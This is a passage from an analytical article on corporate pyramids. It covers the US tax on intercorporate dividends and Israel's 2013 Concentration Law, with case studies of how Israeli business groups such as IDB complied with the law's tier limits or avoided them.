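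Larger stakes in the companies below A make tunneling less attractive because the family bears more of the loss. In the earlier example, the family gained $17.7 million when D sold A a building too cheaply. It would gain $10 million from the same sale if the stake in each company below A were 80%, and only $2.9 million if each were 95%.

If C instead sells its whole stake in D, the family loses its control of D and its share of D's profits, so no wedge remains between the two. The sale also shrinks the group, while buying out the shareholders does not. The tax therefore limits aggregate concentration only where a controller cannot afford the larger stakes or decides they aren't worth the price.

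The family can also postpone the tax, which falls due only when a company pays a dividend. If D retains its profits, the family owes no tax yet and can have D build a factory or buy another company. Almeida and Wolfenzon's theory of pyramids is based on this use of retained profits, so a dividend tax may do little to stop a cash-rich group from expanding.

Delaying a dividend does not reduce the tax rate on it. If D retains $100, grows it to $200 and then pays it out, the tax doubles too. But a controller who mainly wants to run D may never need the dividend. Holding companies with large debts, like many of the utility groups, have less freedom to wait because they need dividends to pay interest. Congress also taxed retained profits in 1936 and 1937. Younger companies, which found it expensive to raise outside money, successfully lobbied for repeal, according to Morck.

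A group can also move money upwards without paying a dividend. If D pays A an inflated management fee, D can deduct the fee from its taxable profits, so only A pays tax on the money. Jackson warned senators in 1935 that groups could still shift earnings through service charges and management fees after losing the right to file consolidated returns. A dividend tax may therefore encourage tunneling unless other rules restrain that tunneling, as the 1935 Act's limits on service charges did for utilities.

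### The present American rule

The tax still exists. An American company that receives a dividend from another one includes it in its income and then subtracts part or all of it, which tax lawyers call the dividends-received deduction. The size of the deduction depends on the stake. Since 2018 the rest has been taxable at the corporate rate of 21%, with these results for the same $100 passed from D to A:

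| Parent's stake in the subsidiary | Deduction | Tax on each payment | Left after three payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% | 0% | $100.00 |
| 20% to under 80% | 65% | 7.35% | $79.53 |
| Under 20% | 50% | 10.5% | $71.69 |

A dividend passed up a chain of 51% stakes loses about a fifth of its value to tax after three payments, far more than it would have lost in 1935. The tax on each payment has barely changed since the early 1980s. It was 6.9% before 1986, when Congress cut the top corporate rate from 46% to 34%. To keep the tax on dividends from falling too, Congress lowered the dividend deduction from 85% to 80%, which left the tax at 6.8%. Congress lowered the deduction again, to 65%, when it cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%.

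The separate rule for stakes under 20% dates from 1987 and had nothing to do with pyramids. After the stock market crash that October, Congress and President Reagan were looking for ways to reduce the budget deficit. The House committee that wrote the rule argued that a company with such a small stake could not be considered the same business as the one paying the dividend, and therefore deserved less relief from double taxation.

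As a result, the highest rate applies to the stakes least likely to give control. The large middle band is also crude. Bank observes that owners of 20% and 79% receive the same deduction, although they have very different degrees of control.

### Practice in other countries

Most governments do not tax dividends that one company pays to another. Morck compared 33 countries using 1997 tax rates and found that only the United States imposed an effective tax on such dividends. Canada, for example, exempts them if the recipient owns at least 10% of the company that pays.

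Morck calculates the total tax on profits that pass up a chain of six companies to a family at the top, using American tax rates from after a 2003 reform. The total is 61.6% of the bottom company's profits, counting the corporate tax at the bottom, a 7% tax on each of the five payments between companies, and the family's own income tax. If the bottom company paid the family directly, the total would be 44.7%. For a Canadian family, the total would be 57.9% in either case, so removing tiers would not reduce it.

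Some countries had such a tax but exempted their largest groups. In India and Korea, special lists of exempt companies included all the firms in the major established groups. Morck suggests that the tax may still have deterred new groups from forming, which would have protected the old ones from competition.

Evidence from Europe suggests that a dividend tax is neither sufficient nor necessary to eliminate pyramids. Italy taxed intercorporate dividends for part of the period after the Second World War, and its groups survived. After it abolished the tax in 1977, pyramids became more common. Britain has exempted these dividends since 1842 but has few pyramids. Morck's later paper attributes this scarcity to a 1968 London Stock Exchange rule that requires anyone who acquires 30% of a listed company to bid for all of it.

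The European Union's Parent-Subsidiary Directive, as Morck describes it, bans taxes on dividends between subsidiaries and parents. It applies to dividends that cross a border between member states, so it does not by itself stop a country from taxing dividends within a purely domestic pyramid. But a government that taxed only domestic chains would give its groups a reason to hold their companies through another member state.

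Israel exempts dividends between companies under section 126(b) of its Income Tax Ordinance if the company paying them earns its income in Israel, but a group that sells shares in an affiliate owes capital gains tax. Botosh points out that these rules can give a group a reason to prefer a pyramid and to avoid dismantling one. The American reforms of 1935 instead taxed the dividends and removed the capital gains tax on liquidated subsidiaries.

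Taxing dividends between companies in Israel might have quickly raised costs for many groups, because they relied on dividends. Companies in business groups paid about 75% of all dividends from Israeli public companies in 2010, and companies with a large wedge between the controlling shareholder's voting rights and cash-flow rights had higher dividend yields than companies without one.

Israel's central bank suggested in its report for 2009 that the government consider an American-style tax. In 2017 the Movement for Quality Government in Israel, a campaign group, proposed ending the exemption to close loopholes in the Concentration Law. The exemption was still in force when Botosh described it in February 2020.

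### Whether the tax is worth keeping

The United States nearly abolished its tax on intercorporate dividends in 2003. President George W. Bush proposed to end the double taxation of dividends, and his plan would have let profits pass through any number of companies without further tax. Congress instead cut the tax that individuals pay on dividends and left the intercorporate tax unchanged.

Morck had argued during that debate for treating the two taxes separately. He accepted that there were strong economic arguments against taxing dividends twice when a company pays them to individuals, but he thought they did not apply to payments between companies, where the tax was meant to make pyramids unprofitable. He argued that pyramids have doubtful value in a rich country. Repealing the tax on payments between companies might allow them to return to the United States for the first time since the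 1930s, he warned, although other American laws might also hold them back.

Critics reply that the tax also falls on many holdings that are not part of pyramids. A witness for the US Chamber of Commerce made this objection in 1935, noting that the tax would apply to any holding of shares, however small. For example, an insurer that owns 2% of a manufacturer pays tax on the dividends it receives, even though it does not control the manufacturer.

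The US Treasury calculated in 2007 that, for a shareholder with a stake under 20%, the tax took an extra $6.83 out of every $100 of corporate earnings. It warned that this discouraged companies from making otherwise profitable investments.

The tax also applies to only a small part of intercorporate dividends. American companies received almost $280 billion in these dividends in 2004, and $51 billion was taxable. The taxable amount included dividends from abroad, which never qualified for the deduction. Bank takes these figures as a sign that the partial deduction accomplishes little.

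In the years Morck examined, dividends on stakes between 20% and 80%, the range typical of pyramids abroad, usually came to about half a percent of American corporate income. He sees such small amounts as a sign of success, because a tax meant to prevent pyramids should collect almost nothing from them. But the amounts would also be small if American companies had lost interest in pyramids for other reasons, so they don't show whether the tax still deters anyone.

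Most proposals for reform have ignored pyramids. In 1979 a committee of the American Bar Association recommended exempting dividends between companies in full, doubting that the small tax had ever achieved its purpose. In 1982 the Harvard law professor William Andrews proposed to exempt dividends from investments that give a company a real role in another business, which could include stakes as low as 10%, and to tax dividends from passive holdings in full. This would make sense for a tax system that tries to treat a parent and its subsidiary as one business, but it would also exempt every link in a chain of 51% stakes while raising the tax on an insurer with a 2% stake.

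In 1937 the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, proposed a rule that would have answered the objection about harmless holdings more directly. It would have exempted dividends, or taxed them lightly, when an operating company paid them to a holding company, and taxed them more heavily when one holding company paid another. A single holding company above a group of factories would then have owed little or no tax, while each holding company added above it would have increased the tax. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

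## Limiting tiers across a whole economy: Israel's 2013 Concentration Law

Unlike the 1935 Act, Israel's Concentration Law limits tiers in every industry, because Israeli groups had spread across so many of them. In 2010 the companies of 24 groups made up about 68% of the stock market's value, and the tallest group had seven tiers. The OECD's *Case study on Israel* puts the figures at 28 groups and 54% of the market's value.

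A tier limit could remove only part of the groups' listed value. According to the OECD study, more than 70 listed companies were in the third tier or lower, and they made up 14% of the market's value. Even if all of them had left their groups, the groups would have kept about three quarters of their listed value. The law's two other main parts deal more directly with the groups' size and reach. One separates large financial businesses from large non-financial ones, and the other requires officials to consider aggregate concentration before they give a powerful group a licence, a contract or a stake in a state company.

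All three parts came from a committee that the government appointed in October 2010. The committee doubted that better governance rules would be enough, because they work poorly when a controller's interests conflict sharply with other shareholders' and do little about risks to the whole financial system. Its main worry about tall pyramids was the wedge between control and ownership, but it chose to limit tiers because companies and regulators can count tiers more easily than measure a wedge. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, approved the law on the night of 9 December 2013, as Globes' *Knesset passes Concentration Law* reported.

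### Which companies count as a tier

A company counts as a tier if its shares or bonds trade on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. This includes private companies that have sold bonds there, as Globes' *Concentration Law will result in many TASE delistings* pointed out while the bill was in committee. Other private companies don't count, and neither do companies whose securities trade only abroad. A family may control two tiers:

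Allowed: Family → private company → listed company 1 → private company → listed company 2

Forbidden: Family → listed company 1 → listed company 2 → listed company 3

The allowed chain has one more company than the forbidden one, but its private companies don't widen the wedge if each has a single owner. With 51% stakes in the two listed companies, the family would then receive 26% of the profits of listed company 2. If the private companies also had outside investors and every stake in the chain were 51%, the family's share would be only 6.8%, compared with 13.3% at the bottom of the forbidden chain. The tier limit therefore does not guarantee a smaller wedge. It protects people who buy securities on the exchange, who can't negotiate their own terms as large investors in private companies often can.

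A holding company that a family owns outright adds nothing to the wedge, but it still counts as a tier if it has sold bonds to the public. Israeli groups relied heavily on such bonds. In 2010 their companies accounted for 68% of the value of the exchange's corporate bonds, according to Botosh.

Israel's securities law already required listed companies to give every share one vote, so a controller who loses a tier can't make up for it by issuing shares with extra votes in a listed company, as a controller in Sweden could. The drafting committee regarded pyramids as a way around the one-vote rule.

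Sacks, in *Developments in the Israeli corporate law*, notes the one exception to the two-tier limit: a group may have three tiers if its uppermost public company has no controlling shareholder. The top company then takes the place of the family, still with only two public tiers below it.

### What counts as control

A company adds a tier to a chain only if the company above controls it. Israeli securities law defines control as the ability to direct a company's activity, excluding any ability that comes only from being a director or officer. The law presumes that anyone who holds half or more of the votes, or of another means of control, has this ability. Relatives, and shareholders who have agreed to vote together, may count as one holder.

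The Concentration Law also adds up the stakes of a "group of holders", meaning a company, its controlling shareholder and every company that either of them controls. If three affiliates each hold 18% of a company, the law counts their stakes as 54%, so the group can't avoid the limit just because none of the three has a majority.

The American presumption of control began at 10% of the votes, and the company had to disprove it. In Israel a holder with less than half the votes may well have control but isn't presumed to, so officials have to examine the facts. In January 2020 the Justice Ministry was still reviewing whether one group controlled a company in which it had cut its stake to 34.9%.

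### Deadlines and enforcement

The law immediately banned new pyramids of more than two tiers. Existing groups had to come down to three tiers by December 2017 and to two by December 2019. The drafting committee had recommended letting existing groups keep three tiers permanently, with stricter governance in the lowest, but the Knesset made no such exemption. It gave existing groups six years so that owners could sell large companies without destabilising the economy.

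In the meantime, companies in the third tier or lower had to follow special rules on who sat on their boards. Globes reported that most directors had to be independent, though exceptions could lower the proportion to a third. Sacks warned that the rules might cause the upper companies to lose control of the lower ones before the deadline, which could trigger clauses in loans and other contracts that apply when control of a company changes.

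A group could remove a tier by selling a company, merging it with its parent, buying out its public shareholders or repaying its public bonds. If it missed the deadline, it faced a forced sale by a trustee. XBMA's *Israel’s Anti-Concentration Law*, a late-2017 commentary for deal-makers, argues that the law limits only the number of public tiers, so a group may also comply by moving a company from one affiliate to another.

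On that reading, the Israeli limit has no equivalent of the American rule against "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated structures. Israeli officials can count tiers and dispute who controls what, but they don't have to decide whether a company is useful. This spares them the long arguments the SEC had with utility groups and gives Israeli business groups more freedom to reorganize.

### Separating finance from industry

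Israel had tried a narrower separation before. After a government committee reported in 1995, banks could no longer control non-financial companies and had to sell holdings such as the industrial company Koor. Business groups were among the buyers, and the sale of so many companies helped the large groups to form. The ban still allowed a family to own both a bank and factories.

Besides favouring its own affiliates, a group with a bank or insurer may learn the business secrets of rivals that come to it for a loan, and losses in its other businesses can endanger savers' money. The Concentration Law therefore keeps the largest businesses of each kind apart. It applies to two categories, whose thresholds were as follows when the law passed:

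- A significant non-financial corporation has annual turnover or total credit, across its group, of more than NIS 6 billion (new shekels), or about $1.7 billion in 2013. A company that the authorities have declared a monopoly qualifies with a turnover of more than NIS 2 billion. The Knesset added this lower threshold, which the drafting committee had not proposed.
- A significant financial entity is a bank, insurer, pension manager or other manager of clients' money whose group has more than NIS 40 billion of assets, or about $11.2 billion in 2013.

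The NIS 6 billion and NIS 40 billion thresholds change each January with consumer prices, so the current ones are higher. The law sets these limits on ownership:

| Holder | Limit |
|---|---|
| A significant non-financial corporation, or whoever controls it | No control of a significant financial entity, and a stake of at most 10% in one (5% if nobody controls it) |
| Anyone with more than 5% of a significant non-financial corporation | No control of a significant financial entity, though a smaller stake is allowed |
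| A bank, insurer or other financial entity | A stake of at most 10% in a significant non-financial corporation |

The stricter 5% limit makes sense because a small stake gives its holder more influence when no other shareholder has control. Banks have additional rules.

These limits also apply to unlisted companies, so a group can't avoid them by taking a company private, as it can with the tier limit. Ynetnews' *Israel passes law to break up big conglomerates* gave the example of Delek Group, an energy and property business that would have to decide whether to keep Phoenix Holdings, the owner of an insurer. Eight groups faced this kind of choice. They had until December 2019, or December 2017 if they had expanded by buying another company. If a group kept too large a stake, the regulator could ask a court to appoint a receiver to sell it.

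The law also bars anyone from being a director or executive of both a significant financial entity and a significant non-financial corporation, even if the two belong to different groups. The ban extends to people whose relative, partner or business associate holds such a post at the other type of firm.

Size alone determines who is on the lists. In September 2019 the 21 significant non-financial groups included family groups such as Azrieli, the state's electricity and water companies, and three non-profit health funds. A family whose industrial business is below the threshold may still control a very large bank, as Shari Arison did when her group wanted to build a railway in Jerusalem.

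### Licences, contracts and state companies

Much of what large groups own in Israel depends on rights that the state grants, such as licences to generate electricity or run a port. Officials used to award these mainly on price or on the immediate benefit to the public. When they did consider competition, they looked at the industry concerned and not at what else the bidder owned.

The Concentration Law requires a regulator to consult the Concentration Committee before giving a "concentrated entity" a right in essential infrastructure. The head of the Competition Authority chairs the committee, and the other two members are the Finance Ministry's director-general and the head or a deputy head of the National Economic Council. An annex to the law lists the essential infrastructure, including mobile telephony, desalination, gas, buses and toll roads.

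A business is a concentrated entity if it meets any one of five tests. In September 2019, 75 groups did, and 13 of them met more than one:

| Test | Groups |
|---|---|
| Has influence in broadcast or print media | 30 |
| Carries out at least half the activity in a market where it holds essential infrastructure | 21 |
| Is a significant non-financial corporation | 21 |
| Is a significant financial entity | 18 |
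| Holds at least ten licences or contracts across at least four infrastructure sectors | 2 |

The first list, in December 2014, had only 31 groups, which controlled some 2,500 companies. The increase to 75 is weak evidence that concentration rose, because the early lists omitted some radio stations, newspapers and television channels that met the media test.

The regulator must consider the Committee's published opinion, but the OECD describes this as a duty to consult, which leaves the decision with the regulator. The Committee issued 27 opinions between 2015 and 2019. A separate provision requires regulators to consider competition within the industry as well, for every applicant. For example, the head of the Competition Authority opposed letting the bus company Egged bid to run light rail in Jerusalem, where it already ran many of the buses. Egged could take part after it agreed to give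 up some of its bus routes.

The law does not specify how to measure aggregate concentration, so the Committee developed its own method, which it published in March 2019. The Committee assesses how essential a group's industries are, how large the group is relative to the economy, and how much influence it has over regulators. Signs of influence include frequent meetings with officials, heavy lobbying and ownership of news media. The Committee also considers whether a group has a strong labour union, since an employer might use the threat of a strike to pressure the government. The method does not weight these factors, and much of it depends on data that other agencies may not share.

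The Committee first tried a general rule. In 2015 the government planned to sell up to 20% of the postal company, and the Committee recommended barring "exceptionally concentrated" bidders, such as financial groups with more than NIS 120 billion of assets. In 2018 it withdrew this advice and proposed letting anyone enter the early rounds and checking concentration afterwards. Its two most important cases also depended on the circumstances of a particular group.

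### The Idan Ofer group: electricity in return for television

Companies in Idan Ofer's group applied for licences to generate more than 175 megawatts of electricity, which the law treats as essential infrastructure. In its first opinion, in August 2017, the Committee found that the group met several of the tests. The group was a significant non-financial corporation and carried out more than half of the country's quarrying, oil refining and extraction of Dead Sea minerals. It also held about 20 rights in nine infrastructure sectors and a stake in the television broadcaster Reshet and, through it, in a national television news company.

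The Committee calculated that the 2016 sales of two subsidiaries, Israel Chemicals and Oil Refineries, equalled 3.32% of Israel's GDP. This figure overstates their weight, because sales include the cost of materials such as crude oil, while GDP counts only the value companies add. But no other private business had higher domestic sales, and only one significant non-financial corporation had more local credit. The group was also in constant contact with the Energy Ministry, which the Committee saw as a risk to the ministry's independence. The Committee concluded that this was the most concentrated group in Israel and opposed another licence for its electricity company, Tzomet.

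In January 2019 the Committee agreed to the licences on condition that the group sell all its media holdings and stay out of the Israeli media for 25 years. The Committee called media ownership a "force multiplier", because a group that can decide what the news covers has more power over the officials whose approval it needs in every other industry. It judged that the benefit of removing this power outweighed the harm of letting the group expand in electricity.

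The agreement went further than the law in one respect, because the group also promised not to own news websites or companies that buy advertising space, neither of which the law counts as media. A flat refusal would not have achieved this, since it would have left the group with its television stake. But the agreement let Israel's most concentrated group grow larger, and officials will have to check until the 2040s that it keeps its promise.

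### The Arison group: a bank and a railway

The builder Shikun & Binui wanted to bid for a contract to plan, build and operate light rail lines in Jerusalem. Its controlling shareholder, Shari Arison, also controlled Bank Hapoalim, which had NIS 448 billion of assets in 2016, about 29% of the banking system's total. That made Shikun & Binui part of a concentrated entity, even though Arison's non-financial businesses had not yet reached the NIS 6 billion threshold.

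The Committee was concerned about the group's combination of businesses. Shikun & Binui operated in desalination, electricity and toll roads, and the bank lent to many projects in these fields. The group dealt regularly with the transport and energy ministries and with the central bank. It owned no major news outlet, as far as the opinion shows, but it was one of Israel's largest advertisers, and the Committee thought its advertising might give it influence over news coverage. The Committee recommended keeping Shikun & Binui out of the tender.

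Arison agreed to sell Shikun & Binui on 13 June 2018, for NIS 1.1 billion. The company then no longer belonged to a concentrated entity, so the recommendation lapsed. Botosh suggests that the opinion may have influenced the structure of the group, but he gives its date as 5 June 2017 in one place and 5 June 2018 in another. If the later date is right, the sale came eight days after the opinion, and Arison had almost certainly begun negotiating before it was issued. The 2018 document is titled an additional opinion, so there may have been one in each year. Arison also had another reason to sell, because the Committee expected her non-financial businesses to pass NIS 6 billion in 2017, after which the separation rules would have prevented her from keeping both those businesses and the bank.

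Both cases arose because a group needed something from the state. A group that buys an established private business may not need a new right, and then the Committee has no say. A Hebrew law review article, *פיקוח על מיזוגים כפתרון (חלקי) לבעיית הריכוזיות הכלל-משקית* (2024), argues that Israel's economy remains highly concentrated and the 2013 law is not enough, and proposes merger control as a partial remedy. Botosh notes that the annex omits banking, insurance, medicine and online media, so a regulator can allocate rights in those fields without consulting the Committee about aggregate concentration.

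### The credit limits that never took effect

Sections 26 and 27 required the finance minister and the central bank governor to limit how much financial institutions could lend to a business group. The first directives were due in December 2014. When Botosh reviewed the law in February 2020, neither section had been used.

In November 2014 a government committee on debt settlements recommended that no group receive more than 5% of all business credit in the economy. A group would have to report to the Concentration Committee when it passed 3% and disclose this in its accounts when it passed 4.5%. The government put the proposal into a draft law in 2015 but never introduced it as a bill.

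In practice, nobody could add up a group's debts. A bank knows what it has lent to a group, but not what the group owes to other banks, insurers and pension funds. Supervisors could give orders to lenders but not to borrowers. The 2015 draft would have solved this by making each group responsible for staying under the limit. Botosh observes that the state would otherwise, in effect, need a central record of lending by every kind of financial institution.

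Other rules fill part of the gap. The central bank lets a bank lend at most 25% of its core capital to one group of borrowers, and a pension fund or insurer may lend a group at most 10% of its assets. These limits protect each lender from a default, but a group can still borrow up to the limit from several lenders at once.

The missing limit on debt matters because debt can replace tiers, as it did in the American utility groups. Under the Israeli tier limit, a controller with only two tiers can still direct a great deal of capital through a small stake if the companies raise most of their money from bonds.

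The law also required a team of senior officials to review the separation of finance from industry by December 2019. That month the government was still deciding who would coordinate it, and the Finance Ministry expected a first meeting in March 2020. The Bank of Israel's *חוק לקידום התחרות בשוק הבנקאות (תיקוני חקיקה), התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), a legislative text on banking competition from July 2026, provides for a similar team to monitor that law's effects on competition and the economy.

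## How Israeli groups complied with the tier limit or avoided it

The Concentration Law directly affected 37 listed affiliates, according to Hamdani and colleagues. The tier limit applied to 28 of them, and the rule separating finance from industry applied to the other nine. In 21 cases the group delisted the company or merged it with another affiliate, so the business stayed in the group. In most of the others, the group sold the company, lost it to creditors or spread its shares so widely that nobody controlled it.

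The IDB group had the most companies to remove, and it used nearly all of these methods. In 2010 it had 27 of the 67 Israeli companies in the third tier or lower, according to a Securities Authority count that XBMA reports. By September 2017 only 13 such companies remained, seven of them in IDB.

### Buying out shareholders and merging companies

Suppose a family owns 51% of listed company 1, which owns 51% of listed company 2, which owns 51% of listed company 3. Company 3 is worth NIS 1 billion, so company 2 can buy the remaining 49% at the market price for NIS 490 million. Company 3 then leaves the exchange and stops counting as a tier:

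| | Before the buyout | After the buyout |
|---|---|---|
| Public tiers | 3 | 2 |
| Family's share of company 3's profits | 13.3% | 26% |
| Family's gain from moving NIS 100 million from company 3 to company 2 | NIS 12.7 million | Nothing |
| Businesses under the family's control | 3 | 3 |

The buyout removes the wedge between companies 2 and 3, so the family no longer has a reason to move value from one to the other. It could still gain by moving value up to company 1, where its share is 51%, and it still controls the same three businesses. Hamdani and colleagues conclude that these buyouts addressed some concerns about minority shareholders but did not reduce aggregate concentration, at least in the short run.

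They describe controllers as paying for the buyouts from their "deep pockets", which makes the law resemble a one-time tax on wealth. But in this example company 2 pays, so the family bears only 26% of the cost, or NIS 127 million. The outside shareholders of companies 1 and 2 bear the rest and receive a matching share of company 3's profits. If company 2 borrows the money, nobody has to pay immediately.

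Buyouts were affordable for the country as a whole. In June 2013 Globes calculated that the public held about NIS 10 billion of shares in the companies that groups would have to sell or absorb. Under the bill then before the Knesset, a controller would need the agreement of 50% of the shareholders, instead of 95%, to buy out a company in the third tier or lower.

J.O.E.L., an affiliate of the Equital group, was worth NIS 4.25 billion when it left the exchange in February 2019. In an earlier case, the IDB company Discount Investments absorbed another IDB company, Koor Industries, of which it already owned 67%. The merger valued Koor at $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Israel* (2014), which dates it to March 2014. Botosh dates Koor's delisting to December. Removing a company from the middle of a chain moves every company below it up one tier, so a single merger can bring several companies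 closer to compliance.

The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange estimated that groups delisted companies worth NIS 30.6 billion while removing tiers. About NIS 15.8 billion stayed on the exchange as part of the parent companies' value. The other NIS 14.8 billion left the exchange when outside buyers took over the pesticide maker Adama and the medical-device maker Given Imaging, and when Clal Industries went private.

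Botosh's list suggests that the law had little to do with these three departures. None of the companies gave the law as a reason, and Adama and Clal Industries had left before it took effect. But some groups had started restructuring in late 2011, after the drafting committee published its first proposals.

### Selling companies, losing them and dispersing the shares

A group can remove a tier by selling a company to an outsider, but the controller then loses the business too. Given Imaging, for example, was in IDB's fifth tier before it was sold. Hamdani and colleagues found that most groups that sold companies after 2013 were in financial trouble, so the law was seldom their only reason to sell.

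Creditors forced Nochi Dankner, who had controlled IDB since the early 2000s, to give up control in a debt settlement. Eduardo Elsztain, an Argentine property investor, and Mordechay Ben-Moshe, an Israeli businessman, each put $180 million into the group, according to Jewish Business News' *Ben Moshe Elsztain Fighting Over 78 Million in IDB Stock* (2015). They took joint control in 2014 but soon disputed who could buy new shares, and Elsztain ended up in control. IDB was still a tall pyramid after the settlement.

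A group that can't find a buyer may disperse the shares instead. Property & Building, an IDB affiliate, distributed its stake in the fruit exporter Mehadrin, which announced on 12 December 2019 that it no longer had a controlling shareholder. The SEC had used the same method on American utility groups.

### IDB's sale to its own controller

In August 2017 Elsztain's longest chain had four tiers, one more than the law would allow from that December:

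Elsztain → IDB Development → Discount Investments → Property & Building → Gav-Yam

IDB Development counted as a tier because its bonds traded on the exchange, although its shares did not. The fourth tier included Mehadrin and two property companies, Ispro and Gav-Yam, the latter of which rents out offices and other commercial property. If IDB missed the deadline, a trustee could take over the shares of all three.

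IDB told the Securities Authority that it couldn't remove a tier in time by the usual methods. It proposed to sell Discount Investments to a new private company that Elsztain would also control:

Elsztain → private company → Discount Investments → Property & Building → Gav-Yam

IDB Development would remain under Elsztain but outside this chain. The private company would have no listed shares or bonds, so the chain would have only three tiers.

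Globes' *IDB to transfer Discount Investment to new co* reports that the buyer would pay IDB the whole price of the shares, NIS 1.77 billion, with a bond instead of cash. The bond was due in December 2022, with an option to extend to 2025, and was secured by the shares. The buyer planned to pay the 5.5% interest, about NIS 97 million a year, from Discount Investments' dividends.

Justice Ministry officials warned that the sale would set a precedent and leave them unable to stop other groups from avoiding the law in the same way. The justice minister, Ayelet Shaked, at first ordered regulations to block it. A month later she accepted the Securities Authority's advice that the state should not change the rules so close to the deadline, as reported in Globes' *Shaked to let IDB exploit Concentration Law loophole*. Her ministry said it would consider closing the loophole if other companies tried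 to use it.

IDB completed the sale on 22 November 2017, 18 days before the deadline. The sale moved four companies from the third tier to the second and left three in the third. In XBMA's commentary, a lawyer argues that the sale broke neither the letter nor the spirit of the law.

The arrangement complied with the letter of the law, which counts only public tiers, but the claim that it complied with the spirit is weak. The committee that proposed the law was worried about controllers who run large groups with other people's money. Elsztain kept control of Discount Investments through a private company that had borrowed the entire purchase price from IDB, which owed its bondholders NIS 3.95 billion. The law did not count this private company, although it stood between Elsztain and Gav-Yam's outside shareholders.

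### Whether 34.9% of Gav-Yam was still control

The law would allow only two tiers from December 2019, and the chain from Discount Investments to Gav-Yam still had three. To comply, the group could merge Property & Building into Discount Investments, merge Gav-Yam into Property & Building, or give up control of Gav-Yam.

In June 2019 Discount Investments offered to buy out Property & Building's outside shareholders. Psagot, an investment house with 7% of the shares, objected, and the offer failed. Psagot feared that the buyout would make it easier for Property & Building to do deals with Elsztain's other companies, according to Globes' *Elsztain sells 11.7% of Bayside* (2019). Management said it wanted a larger indirect share of Gav-Yam (Bayside in English) to make up for the shares that Property & Building would have to sell.

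Property & Building then began to reduce its 51.7% stake in Gav-Yam. At the end of June it sold 11.7% of the company to investment institutions for NIS 460 million. By September it held 34.9% and declared that it no longer controlled Gav-Yam.

The Justice Ministry was not convinced, because Property & Building still had three of the seven seats on Gav-Yam's board. Two campaign groups, Financial Justice and Lobby 99, wrote to the ministry that December. They pointed out that no other shareholder had a stake of similar size and argued that Elsztain still controlled the board.

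If they were right, selling shares had widened the wedge. In July 2016 Discount Investments owned 76.5% of Property & Building, according to Dun & Bradstreet's *Holding & Investment Companies* (2016). With that stake, Discount Investments' share of Gav-Yam's profits would have fallen from 39.6% to 26.7% while its power over the company stayed the same. A rule that leads a controller to sell shares narrows the wedge only if the controller actually loses control.

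Gav-Yam added an independent director, and in May 2020 Property & Building agreed to sell another 4.96% of the company to a private investor for NIS 191 million. The sale brought its stake to just under 30%, at an expected loss of NIS 32 million. Globes' *Property & Building sells further 5% of Bayside* reported that the ministry might drop its inquiry, though it could still go to court. Within months, Elsztain lost control of the group because IDB collapsed.

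### The group after 2020

In September 2020 Elsztain failed to pay IDB NIS 70 million that he had promised in writing, which led to IDB's liquidation. Judge Hagai Brenner of the Tel Aviv District Court appointed receivers for the 70.2% stake in Discount Investments that Elsztain's private company had pledged as security. The private company owed IDB NIS 2.049 billion, according to Discount Investment Corporation's *Court Decision Regarding the Receivers’ Motion to Approve Mega Or’s Proposal* (2020). This was more than the stake's original price, which suggests that the company had repaid little or nothing.

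Mega Or, a listed property company headed by Zahi Nahmias, offered NIS 950 million for the stake. In 2017 Elsztain's company had agreed to pay nearly twice as much for a stake of almost the same size. At Mega Or's price, holders of one series of IDB bonds, who had first claim on the shares, would recover the NIS 889 million they were owed. That would leave about NIS 61 million for the other creditors, but IDB owed NIS 910 million on another series alone.

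Public investors had therefore borne much of the risk of a purchase that kept Elsztain in control. Elsztain also lost a great deal. He told the court that he had invested about NIS 3 billion in IDB and taken nothing out.

Elsztain offered NIS 908 million to redeem the shares, but the judge refused to allow this without a public sale. His companies also argued that Mega Or itself did not comply with the Concentration Law. The bondholders voted overwhelmingly for Mega Or, and Israel's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Elsztain's appeal, as Globes reported in *Elsztain loses Supreme Court Discount Investment sale appeal*. A consortium under Mega Or won the right to buy 82% of Discount Investments, including further shares Elsztain had held.

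Elco, the Salkind brothers' company, agreed to buy 30% of Discount Investments for about NIS 400 million. If Elco had controlled Discount Investments, subsidiaries such as the mobile operator Cellcom would have been in a forbidden third tier. Elco therefore treated its stake as a purely financial investment, according to Elco's *The Salkind Brothers Will Replace Rami Levy*.

*The Salkinds' Path to Discount Investment Is Challenging the Anti-Concentration Law*, a commentary on Elco's own website, predicted that Elco would have a say in running Discount Investments and would have plans for some of Discount's businesses, above all Cellcom.

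Property & Building later took back control of Gav-Yam. It bought the investor Aaron Frenkel's rival stake of 37.22% for NIS 3.1 billion, partly with a bank loan of about NIS 1 billion. This raised its holding to 87%, according to Israel Desks' *Property and Building Corp. Ltd. (PBC) has acquired Aaron Frenkel's 37.22% stake*. In 2022 Discount Investments again included Gav-Yam in its consolidated accounts. A 2026 filing by Gav-Yam still lists Property & Building as its controlling shareholder, with 64.04%.

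The chain that Elsztain had to shorten had thus come back:

Discount Investments → Property & Building → Gav-Yam

The chain had been unlawful under Elsztain. The law has an exception for groups whose top public company has no controlling shareholder, so the chain became lawful under the new investors if none of them controlled Discount Investments, alone or together.

### Gaps in the tier limit

The tier limit counts only companies whose securities trade in Tel Aviv. A company also listed abroad, as Cellcom was in New York in 2013, could therefore stop being a tier by leaving the Tel Aviv exchange. It would still have public shareholders and the same controller.

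A private holding company that counts as a tier only because of its listed bonds can replace them with a bank loan of the same size, which removes a tier without reducing its debt. Banking rules make this harder by limiting loans that cover more than half the price of a controlling stake. A bank's total lending of this kind cannot exceed 70% of its core capital. But these rules did not stop IDB from lending to Elsztain's private company, because IDB was not a bank.

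A third gap is control with less than half the votes, which officials have to prove case by case. They must also keep checking, because a shareholder with 30% may gain control when another large shareholder sells, or lose it when a new one appears. The 1935 Act's presumption of control at 10% would have covered the stakes in both Gav-Yam and Discount Investments, but also many harmless investments.

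In June 2013 the draft law also did not count listed oil and gas exploration partnerships as tiers, though later regulations could include them. The exemption mattered to the Delek group, which had two such partnerships among the 25 largest stocks on the exchange.

A tier limit has little effect on a wide group such as Delek, which held most of its many public subsidiaries side by side and so had only two companies in the third tier. The separation of finance from industry affected Delek much more.

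### How eight groups separated finance from industry

Botosh lists eight groups that controlled both a significant financial entity and a significant non-financial corporation after the law passed. By the end of 2019 none of them controlled both:

| Group | Gave up | Kept | How it separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsztain (IDB) | Clal Insurance | Discount Investments and other businesses | Sold enough shares to lose control, November 2019 |
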